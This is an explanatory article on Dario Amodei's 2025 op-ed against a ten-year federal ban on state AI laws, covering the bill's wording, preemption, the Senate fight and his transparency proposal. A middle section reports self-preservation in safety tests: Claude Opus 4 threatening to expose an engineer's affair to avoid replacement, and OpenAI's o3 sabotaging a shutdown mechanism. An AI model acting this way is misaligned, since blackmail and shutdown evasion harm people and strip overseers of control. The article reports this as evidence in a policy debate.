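# Dario Amodei's 2025 op-ed against a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws

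## The proposal to stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years

On 5 June 2025 the New York Times published an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He opposed a plan, then before Congress, to stop US states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. According to a Reuters summary that the trade association LeadingAge Ohio reposted, he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. This standard would require AI developers to publish how they test their models, what they find and how they reduce the risks.

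People remember the essay partly for the line "in 10 years, all bets are off", which Fortune (2025) was still quoting months later, and partly for its author. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the ban would have freed it from most state AI rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. One of the ten entries in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* is a passage from Amodei. The Senate removed the ban from the tax bill on 1 July 2025.

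### The wording the House passed

The ban was in Section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the package of tax cuts and spending changes at the centre of President Trump's domestic agenda. Section 43201 gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c), headed "Moratorium", would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws regulating AI until ten years after the bill became law, though states could still have passed such laws.

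The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the part of the bill containing the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, Axios (2025) reported on 14 May. *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, says that Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium a "giveaway to big tech" and tried unsuccessfully to strike it. The full House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted at the time that the bill's effects on taxes and spending drew far more attention than the moratorium, so the vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI.

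The wording changed between the two votes. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) contains the draft of 11 May, and the US Congress publishes the text that the House passed.

| | Committee draft | House-passed text |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | Laws "regulating" AI | Laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI |
| Technology covered | Any AI model, AI system or automated decision system | Only those "entered into interstate commerce" |
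| Criminal law | No exception | Exception for provisions that carry a criminal penalty |
| Meaning of "AI system" | List includes "software" and "application" | List omits both words |

A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. The criminal exception was the main concession. The interstate commerce limit probably excluded little, because nearly every commercial AI product crosses state lines. Dropping "software" also changed little, because the definition of an AI model still covered software. Several accounts, including the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, quote the older wording as if it were final.

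The House text took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, where it means roughly a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The text defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI, which would include a hospital scanner with one AI feature. The widest category was the automated decision system, defined as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human decision. This could include a landlord's formula for rating tenants, even if the formula used no AI.

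The exceptions were harder to read. A state could go on enforcing a law under these conditions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect was to clear legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment, or else to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that people adopt AI faster.
- The law placed no "substantive" requirement on AI (design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax and so on), unless the requirement came from federal law, or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
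- Any fee or bond was reasonable, reflected costs and fell equally on comparable non-AI systems.

The word "and" comes before the last condition, so read literally, the exemption covered only laws that met all of them. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first, because no legislature passed it to promote AI. Supporters read the list more generously. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, presented each condition as a separate way to qualify, so that a general law against deceptive practices could still apply to AI. But if each condition were enough alone, any law that charged no fee would be exempt, and the moratorium would have stopped almost nothing. The drafting history also supports the literal reading. The committee had listed the two acceptable purposes separately, and the House text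 joined them with "or" but kept "and" before the condition on fees.

General laws might also have survived because a court could have held that a statute against fraud, for example, does not "regulate" AI, and so had no need to consider the exceptions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main defenders, told a hearing that states could still use consumer protection laws that do not single out AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought it risky to rely on this. "We can't count on the fact that courts will see it this way," she told The Markup (2025). Lawyers found other gaps. McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* pointed out that the bill left "substantive" undefined, and DLA Piper could not tell whether, after the moratorium ended, states could pursue violations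 committed during it.

### Colorado's AI Act as a worked example

Colorado passed the most demanding state AI law of the period in 2024 and replaced it in 2026. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the 2024 act as the only comprehensive state law to put significant duties on AI development. The act covered systems that make "consequential" decisions in fields such as housing, employment, health care and education. It required developers to meet documentation requirements and assess their systems for bias, and made them liable if they did not take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination.

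Suppose a Texas company sells a Colorado employer an AI program that scores job applicants, and Colorado tries to enforce the act against the company. The moratorium would have blocked this, because under it states could not "enforce" laws regulating automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The program is an automated decision system because its scores materially influence hiring, and it entered interstate commerce when the Texas company sold it in Colorado. The act regulates the program in any ordinary sense of the word, because it orders the developer to document the program and check it for bias.

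Colorado would then have needed an exception. The act's purpose was to protect people from discrimination, so it failed the condition about promoting AI, which on the literal reading was enough to disqualify it. On a more lenient reading, it still failed the condition about substantive requirements. The House's list includes "documentation" and "civil liability", and bias assessments fall under "other requirement". No federal law imposed these duties, and Colorado had written them for AI, not for hiring tests in general. The condition on fees could not have exempted the act, and the criminal exception did not apply because the act relied on civil liability. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* likewise concluded that the moratorium would have blocked the Colorado law.

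The employer would probably still have had to obey ordinary discrimination law, as supporters could point out. But Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that courts typically find liability only after discrimination has happened, and mostly against the employer or landlord; suing the software supplier is harder. Colorado had put duties on the developer that applied before anyone used the program, and the moratorium would have suspended those duties.

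### Preemption by way of a budget bill

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Its basis is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law prevail over state law. Courts sometimes infer preemption because state and federal rules conflict or because Congress meant to occupy a whole field. Under this proposal, Congress would have stated it in the law, which lawyers call express preemption. Courts often presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, so unclear wording tends to favour the states, though Frazier and Thierer note a dispute over whether that presumption applies to express preemption.

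Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed reconciliation to pass the moratorium without Democratic votes.

The Byrd Rule limits that shortcut by keeping non-budgetary provisions out of reconciliation bills. Any senator may object to a provision. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The moratorium was at risk of failing two of the rule's six tests, which require that a provision affect the budget and that the effect not be "merely incidental" to some other aim.

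This explains why the ban shared a section with $500 million for government computers. Obernolte argued in committee that the money was the purpose of the provision and the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" for spending it. IAPP reported that Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, spoke of protecting "the integrity of this project". The argument is weak, because the money was for the Commerce Department's own systems, and it is hard to see how Colorado's enforcement against a maker of hiring software would interfere with upgrading them. Supporters also argued that a uniform national market would grow faster and yield more federal tax, but such an effect is close to what "incidental" means. *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas who was doubtful from the start, as saying,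 "That sounds to me like a policy change." Senate Republicans later rewrote the provision around federal broadband grants.

### Removing state rules without a federal rule

Congress has often overridden state law on new technologies, but Fu and Phillips-Robins found this proposal unusual because it offered nothing to replace the state laws. When Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958, it replaced state law with uniform federal rules for the airspace. After California and then other states moved to limit car emissions in the 1960s, carmakers asked for national standards, and Congress overrode state rules in 1967 while letting California seek a waiver. In 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food took effect, Congress barred such state laws and substituted a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the Supreme Court has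 held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also sets up a federal scheme that regulates private actors, a holding states could have cited in court.

Frazier and Thierer offer counter-examples from the 1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state rules that kept companies out of the market, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from placing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. They argue that in both cases Congress removed state rules without putting a new regime in their place. The telephone example is weaker because the Federal Communications Commission already supervised that industry. The tax example fits, but having no such tax is a workable national policy, whereas the moratorium would have suspended rules on hiring, housing and health care for a decade. It is therefore fair to say that Congress seldom overrides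 state rules without replacing them, though it has done so.

### The case for the moratorium and its backers

Supporters first objected to a "patchwork" of differing AI rules in fifty states. A company that trains a large model sells much the same product everywhere. If New York requires one kind of safety report and Illinois another, along with outside audits, the company must pay for it all before it has sold anything, and each additional state adds to its costs. Large firms can hire lawyers to handle this, but Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, told the committee that small innovative companies could not. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators that a patchwork would "significantly impair our ability to do what we need to do".

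The number of bills made the argument urgent. State lawmakers filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reported by the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). By the same count, 28 states and the Virgin Islands adopted or enacted at least 75 measures. Earlier laws had mostly been narrow. Of the 41 states that passed AI laws in 2024, 22 acted against sexual imagery made without consent or involving children, and 17 dealt with political advertising, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. They thought it plausible that model developers would face conflicting rules, but found that this had not yet happened. A supporter of the proposal could accept this and still want to act early, since a single large state can set terms that a national business has to meet.

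Supporters also cited the Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce between the states. "So much of this deployment of AI is obviously interstate commerce," Obernolte said, according to S&P Global. Guthrie mentioned data centres that draw their electricity from a neighbouring state. The critics Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that model development is a national market and the best candidate for federal rules, but they would leave many uses of AI, such as mortgage decisions, largely to the states. The moratorium did not distinguish between model development and those uses.

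Supporters of the proposal argued that state AI laws would help China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on 5 June that a 50-state patchwork of laws would drive AI development abroad and cause America "to lose the AI race to China". Obernolte called a large body of state law "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI". In these remarks, neither man estimated how much state laws had slowed any American developer.

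Obernolte also answered the complaint that Congress was offering nothing in return. He said that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and that their resistance had helped to sink a federal privacy law the year before. On this view, Congress would never manage to legislate unless the states stopped first. He hoped the moratorium would not need to last the full ten years. This was the supporters' best reply, but it depended on Congress using the time to legislate, which Section 43201 did not require.

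The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the measure, according to Bloomberg Government. IAPP reported that Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce argued at a House hearing for "a time out" to settle the question at the federal level. Frazier and Thierer also count as a proponent Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's act. Company executives were more careful in public than their firms' lobbying priorities might suggest. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, favoured "giving the country time", Brown and O'Brien reported. Altman wanted one light federal framework, but when Cruz asked him about a ten-year "learning period" for the states, he said he was "not sure what a 10-year learning period means".

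## What Amodei argued and what he proposed instead

Amodei began his case against the moratorium with a blackmail scenario. In it, a person tells an AI system that a newer model will soon replace it. The system, which can read the person's emails, threatens to forward evidence of an affair to his wife unless he drops the plan. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei wrote that "this scenario isn't fiction" because Anthropic's latest model had shown a few weeks earlier that it could do this.

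### The test behind the story

The model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company's report on its safety tests, testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, and did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

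Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic found such extreme acts rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. It saw no sign of them in ordinary use and concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk. So the 84% figure doesn't show how often an AI assistant in a real office would turn to blackmail. But Amodei claimed only that the model was capable of it, and the test supports that. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, called the test "fictional and highly contrived" but thought it showed that the model could reason unethically when it had no ethical option.

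Amodei also cited findings about two rivals' models. OpenAI's o3 had reportedly written code to prevent its own shutdown, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025). He probably meant a result that Palisade Research, an AI safety firm, posted on 24 May. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reported that o3 occasionally sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. Google, the other rival, had acknowledged that a version of its Gemini model was "approaching a point where it could help people carry out cyberattacks", a line quoted in Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*.

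Amodei compared these exercises to wind-tunnel tests, which expose an aircraft's defects before it carries passengers, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He also acknowledged that AI was already making people more productive in fields such as medicine.

### From voluntary tests to the case against a ban

The public knew about the Claude and Gemini results because the companies had chosen to publish them. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies on testing and disclosure, though no federal statute required either. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he argued that companies might become less willing to disclose as their models grew more powerful, so legal incentives might be needed. This is plausible, since a more capable model can produce more alarming results,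 which gives a company more to lose by publishing them. Nolan reported that by the spring of 2025, Google and OpenAI had already drawn criticism for publishing safety reports on their latest models late or not at all.

Amodei also argued that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year ban. If the moratorium had become law in mid-2025, it would have run until mid-2035, and Congress would have had to judge in advance that no state would need to enforce new AI rules before then. This argument does not depend on his forecast that AI could transform the world within two years, because the ban would still be in force if the transformation took eight.

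Amodei wrote that if the ban passed without a federal plan, there would be "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". The ban would have removed only the states' power to act, and Congress could still have passed an AI law at any time. Amodei's argument therefore depends on a prediction that Congress would not do so soon. Obernolte, who defended the moratorium, thought that Congress would legislate only if the states stopped first. Neither man could prove his prediction, but the consequences of a mistake were unequal. Companies would have to put up with some state rules until Congress replaced them if Amodei was wrong, whereas people harmed by AI could have gone without most state AI protections until 2035 if Obernolte was wrong.

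Amodei preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, and he did not object to preemption itself. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (October 2025), he objected that the moratorium "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative". He disagreed with its supporters largely about timing, because he wanted Congress to have a federal standard ready before it displaced state laws.

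### What he conceded to the other side

Amodei called the motives of the moratorium's supporters "understandable" and acknowledged the fear that inconsistent state laws would burden companies or weaken the United States against China. He said concern about AI was not partisan. He praised the Trump administration for restricting exports of AI chips to China and making it easier to build AI infrastructure at home. According to CryptoSlate, he also supported military use of trusted AI systems.

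The praise for export controls reflected company policy. In March 2025 Anthropic had asked the White House to tighten them further. The controls gave Amodei an answer to the argument about China made by the ban's supporters, because a country can deny its rival advanced chips without exempting its own companies from state law. He made this argument directly in his October statement, where he wrote that the real risk to American leadership was filling China's data centres with American chips, and that a single state law applying only to the largest companies mattered much less.

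### The transparency standard

In place of the moratorium, Amodei asked the White House and Congress to work together on a transparency standard. Developers of the most powerful models would have to adopt policies for testing them and publish, on their own websites, how they planned to test for and reduce national security and other risks. They would also have to disclose what they had done to make sure a model was safe before releasing it. Amodei expected the disclosures to inform the public and help lawmakers decide whether to require more.

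In the meantime, Amodei said states could pass laws that were "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". A federal standard could later supersede them. This was a real concession to anyone worried about a patchwork of state laws, but it left the status of broader ones unclear. Colorado's AI Act, for example, went well beyond the transparency laws he recommended, yet he opposed stopping the state from enforcing it.

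A federal rule on how frontier developers test their models would not have replaced Colorado's rules on hiring software. According to The Hill, the federal standard would preempt only narrow state transparency laws, so Colorado's act would not have been affected. CryptoSlate wrote more loosely that the standard could preempt "state measures". A state's broad AI law might therefore have survived or been preempted, depending on which version Congress chose.

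### The detail Anthropic added in July 2025

Anthropic published a fuller version of the proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, on 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate removed the moratorium. The document offered a framework that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt.

The proposal would have applied only to the largest developers. Anthropic suggested identifying them by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of about $100 million, or research and development or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. The spending threshold would cover a laboratory that spends billions on a powerful model before it has sold anything. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model would be exempt. Anthropic itself would be covered, since its revenue had grown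 in nine months from a rate of $1 billion a year to $7 billion, according to Amodei's October statement.

A company above the thresholds would have these duties:

- Write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks. These must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from "misaligned model autonomy", roughly an AI system acting on its own in ways its developers did not intend.
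- Publish this framework on its website, with sensitive details removed if necessary, and certify that it is following it.
- Publish a system card when it releases a model, summarising the tests, their results and any safeguards the results called for, and update the card if it substantially changes the model.
- Tell the truth about whether it is complying. Lying about this would break the law.

Anthropic also proposed to use the last duty to protect whistleblowers. Existing protections generally cover employees who report a breach of the law, and a company that breaks a voluntary safety promise may not have broken any law. If lying about compliance were illegal, an employee who exposed such a lie could rely on those protections.

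As Anthropic described the framework, the list of risks developers had to cover left out cyberattacks, although Amodei had used Gemini's growing ability to assist them as one of his examples in June. It also left out discrimination in hiring, housing and credit, the main concern of Colorado's act. Developers could have covered these risks voluntarily.

Under Amodei's proposal, a rival whose model resorted to blackmail as readily as Claude Opus 4 would have had to explain in its published framework how it assessed the risk of misaligned autonomy. If it had run a test like Anthropic's, its system card would have had to summarise the method and the result. But developers would have chosen their own tests, so a company that never looked for blackmail would have had nothing to report. A company that found it could still have released the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, because the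 proposal gave no regulator the power to stop a release.

Anthropic deliberately kept the proposal light. It argued that methods of testing AI go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do more harm than good. Amodei's argument that AI changes quickly was therefore a reason to avoid detailed regulation as well as a long ban. A modest proposal also suited the political climate, as Axios described the Trump administration at the time as uninterested in strict rules.

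Amodei gave a fuller defence in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form AI's risks would take, and a law written too early could have created pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws later. He admitted that transparency had never been enough, and by then he wanted binding rules. The defence is reasonable, but it applies only if developers look for the right problems and publish what they find. The 2025 proposal could guarantee only part of that.

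### The two-year forecast at December 2026

Amodei wrote that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years", which means by June 2027. Because he wrote "could", no outcome would strictly prove the forecast wrong, but there are two reasonable ways to judge whether events have gone the way he expected.

One is by what AI can do. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic defined "powerful AI" by four properties:

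- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines.
- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work.
- It can work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, though in its full submission it wrote more cautiously that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025).

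The other way is to look at AI's effects. If the change is fundamental, people who do not work in AI should be able to see it. For example, AI might do a large share of ordinary paid work, or change employment and profits enough to show up clearly in national statistics. This measure is stricter and closer to what Amodei wrote, since he predicted a changed world and not just better software.

His own dates have slipped since then. In January 2026 he expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for powerful AI, within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June 2026 he thought it likely if AI's scaling laws (the observed tendency of models to improve with more computing power) held for "a year or two longer". That puts powerful AI somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028, about a year later than Anthropic had first expected. The delay is large for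 a forecast that covered only two years, although a year is not much when predicting a new technology.

With six months left, AI's abilities have come much closer to the forecast than its effects have. Mathematics is the clearest case. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Few people would have thought this likely when the essay appeared.

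Progress in coding has been just as plain, at least inside the AI industry. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models had struggled to produce one coherent line of code four years earlier, and now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. Human attention was now the limit, because even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic sells these tools and has rebuilt its work around them, so these findings are better evidence of what is possible than of what most firms are doing.

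Paid remote work is a better guide to the wider economy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. The typical project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

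The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026. Part of the rise came from a second AI agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is about sixteen times the October 2025 rate, although the model still failed on more than half of the projects.

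These systems also fall short of a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's overall ranking of AI capabilities, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. A system can therefore prove a famous conjecture and still be unable to do a researcher's job reliably, which helps explain why the economic effects have been smaller than one might expect from the headlines about mathematics.

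Business use of AI has grown slowly, and recent figures don't suggest that it has transformed the economy. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.

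The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Wilmers and colleagues report a similar pattern at Anthropic, where junior positions have made up a smaller share of technical hiring. But according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that clients set larger budgets for AI-related projects. For the forecast to come true by this stricter measure,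 AI would have to spread through ordinary firms much faster in the next six months than it has in the past eighteen.

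## Responses to the op-ed and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote

The libertarian magazine Reason responded to the op-ed by accusing Amodei of wanting the federal government to obstruct his rivals. It argued that people should be sceptical whenever the head of an established company asks for more regulation, because new rules can keep competitors out and protect the profits of existing companies.

### The charge that Amodei wanted to burden his rivals

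David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made much the same accusation in October 2025. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that he said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's advantage. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, not to the op-ed.

Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published that month. He pointed to SB 53, a California transparency law the company had backed, which exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

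This is a good answer for small companies. But Reason was worried about companies that might build competing models, and most startups that buy Claude are not among them. A rival with $600 million in revenue would have to comply with SB 53, and the example threshold Anthropic gave in July 2025 was only about $100 million. Anthropic already published its tests, but a rival that did not would bear a new cost. Still, publishing a safety policy and test results costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it's hard to see that keeping a serious competitor out. The charge is still right that Amodei asked for a law his company would find easy to obey.

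Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, also defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys". Greylock has invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), so his praise is weak evidence.

### Objections to the test and to fifty state laws

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that the blackmail test was "very contrived" and that nobody has to ask an AI system to turn itself off. His first point is fair, but he overlooks the danger that a person can give in to blackmail even when the off switch works.

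Mittelsteadt also said AI that finds security flaws can help defenders patch them, and that no American law would stop bad actors abroad. Both points are true, but Amodei's examples came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and an American law would apply to all three.

Mittelsteadt objected more strongly to state transparency laws. Amodei wanted states to be free to pass narrow ones until Congress acted. Mittelsteadt thought fifty of them would be a burden and could "actually make models less legible", perhaps because fifty kinds of report are harder to compare than one. He called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go", so he and Amodei disagreed mainly about what states should do before Congress acted. Overlapping state laws would be a nuisance if they lasted a year, but over a decade they would look much like the patchwork that the moratorium's supporters feared.

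Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that defended the moratorium, complained that Amodei had made state regulation sound milder than it was. He said the leading state bills included audits, algorithm assessments and consumer disclosures, and that some had criminal penalties. Chilson thought the real choice was between a "transparency-only federal floor" and "intrusive state regimes". He was right about the bills, as Colorado's AI Act shows, but the Senate did not face that choice because it was not considering a federal transparency rule. Criminal penalties were also a poor example, because the text the House passed would have left them in force.

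### Safety advocates who wanted more

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI complained instead that the op-ed asked for too little. In *AI #120*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called Amodei's request a bare minimum, though "extremely helpful" in the circumstances. He noted that Amodei seemed to be asking only for things Anthropic was already doing. He also found the essay much milder than he would expect from someone who believes that AI threatens humanity's existence, and suggested reading it as an olive branch to people who wanted no rules at all.

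Mowshowitz collected other reactions. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, praised Anthropic for opposing the ban and distinguished between replacing state rules with federal ones and replacing them with "NOTHING AT ALL". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded to the most popular reader comment at the New York Times, in which the reader claimed that Amodei asked for regulation only because he knew none would come. Adler suggested calling his bluff by passing regulation.

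On 30 May, before the essay appeared, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company had angered White House officials working on AI policy by lobbying members of Congress against the moratorium. The essay made that campaign public and put Amodei at odds with TechNet, a trade association to which Anthropic belonged. TechNet had suggested a federal moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

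### The Senate ties the moratorium to broadband money

The Senate Commerce Committee released its version of the moratorium on 5 June, the day the op-ed appeared. The House text would have bound every state, but the committee made compliance a condition of receiving money from BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband grant programme. Axios reported that states that regulated AI would be ineligible for a new $500 million in funding.

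The committee made the ban a condition of a grant to try to satisfy the Byrd Rule. Law professor Gabriel Weil called the new money "a fig leaf" and expected the Senate parliamentarian to reject the provision anyway, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

The Senate parliamentarian approved the moratorium on 21 June. The ruling shocked lobbyists who opposed it, and one of them told Obsolete that it had surprised senators too. The approved text called the moratorium a "temporary pause", but it would still last ten years. Axios (2025) reported that the text set aside $25 million for agreements on AI infrastructure, which helped it win approval, and that official estimates now showed parts of the section having a small effect on the budget.

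Another dispute was over how much money a state could lose. Supporters spoke of the new $500 million, but Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the legal research organisation Institute for Law and AI, that the whole $42.45 billion was at stake. One clause applied the moratorium only to states that took money made available after the bill became law. But another let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds", without specifying new grants, from any state that broke the moratorium's terms. A state that accepted a small new grant and later enforced an AI law could therefore lose its entire BEAD award, even if it didn't realise the moratorium covered that law.

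The existing programme, BEAD, was about 85 times the size of the new fund. A state with the same share of both would risk about $85 for each new dollar it accepted. Obsolete pointed out that the pressure would fall hardest on rural states with small budgets, many of them Republican. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from BEAD, but the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and only 0.3% of New York's.

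Bullock and Arnold saw a danger even for states that turned down the new money. If the Commerce Department took back an old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the money again. On 26 June the parliamentarian reopened her ruling, and Republicans revised the text. According to Obsolete, the revision made clear that only states taking new money would put their old grants at risk. Arnold and Bullock's *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) still found that a court would most likely read the 30 June text as reaching all $42.45 billion.

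They also thought that private companies could probably enforce the moratorium. Under the text, no participating state "may enforce" a law regulating AI, and nothing made the Commerce Department the only enforcer. Courts had read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing private parties to sue. An AI company that expected a state to act against it could ask a federal court to rule in its favour first, or wait for the state to sue and use the moratorium as a defence.

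The right to sue mattered because companies could have used it even if the government chose not to act against a state law. A governor might have trusted the Trump administration not to take back broadband money over a popular child-safety law, but any company subject to that law could still have asked a court to block it.

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise and the ELVIS Act

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic in the Senate. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices and likenesses. She had also spent years trying to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill for which she needed the goodwill of Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman and the moratorium's main Senate sponsor.

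On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and gave examples of the "generally applicable" laws that states could keep enforcing. These included laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and rights to a person's name, image, voice and likeness, so the ELVIS Act appeared to be safe.

The laws on the list were exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium* (2025), a second commentary under that title, explained the same evening. A court could easily call the ELVIS Act's burden disproportionate, because the act is aimed almost entirely at AI and AI companies bear nearly all its costs.

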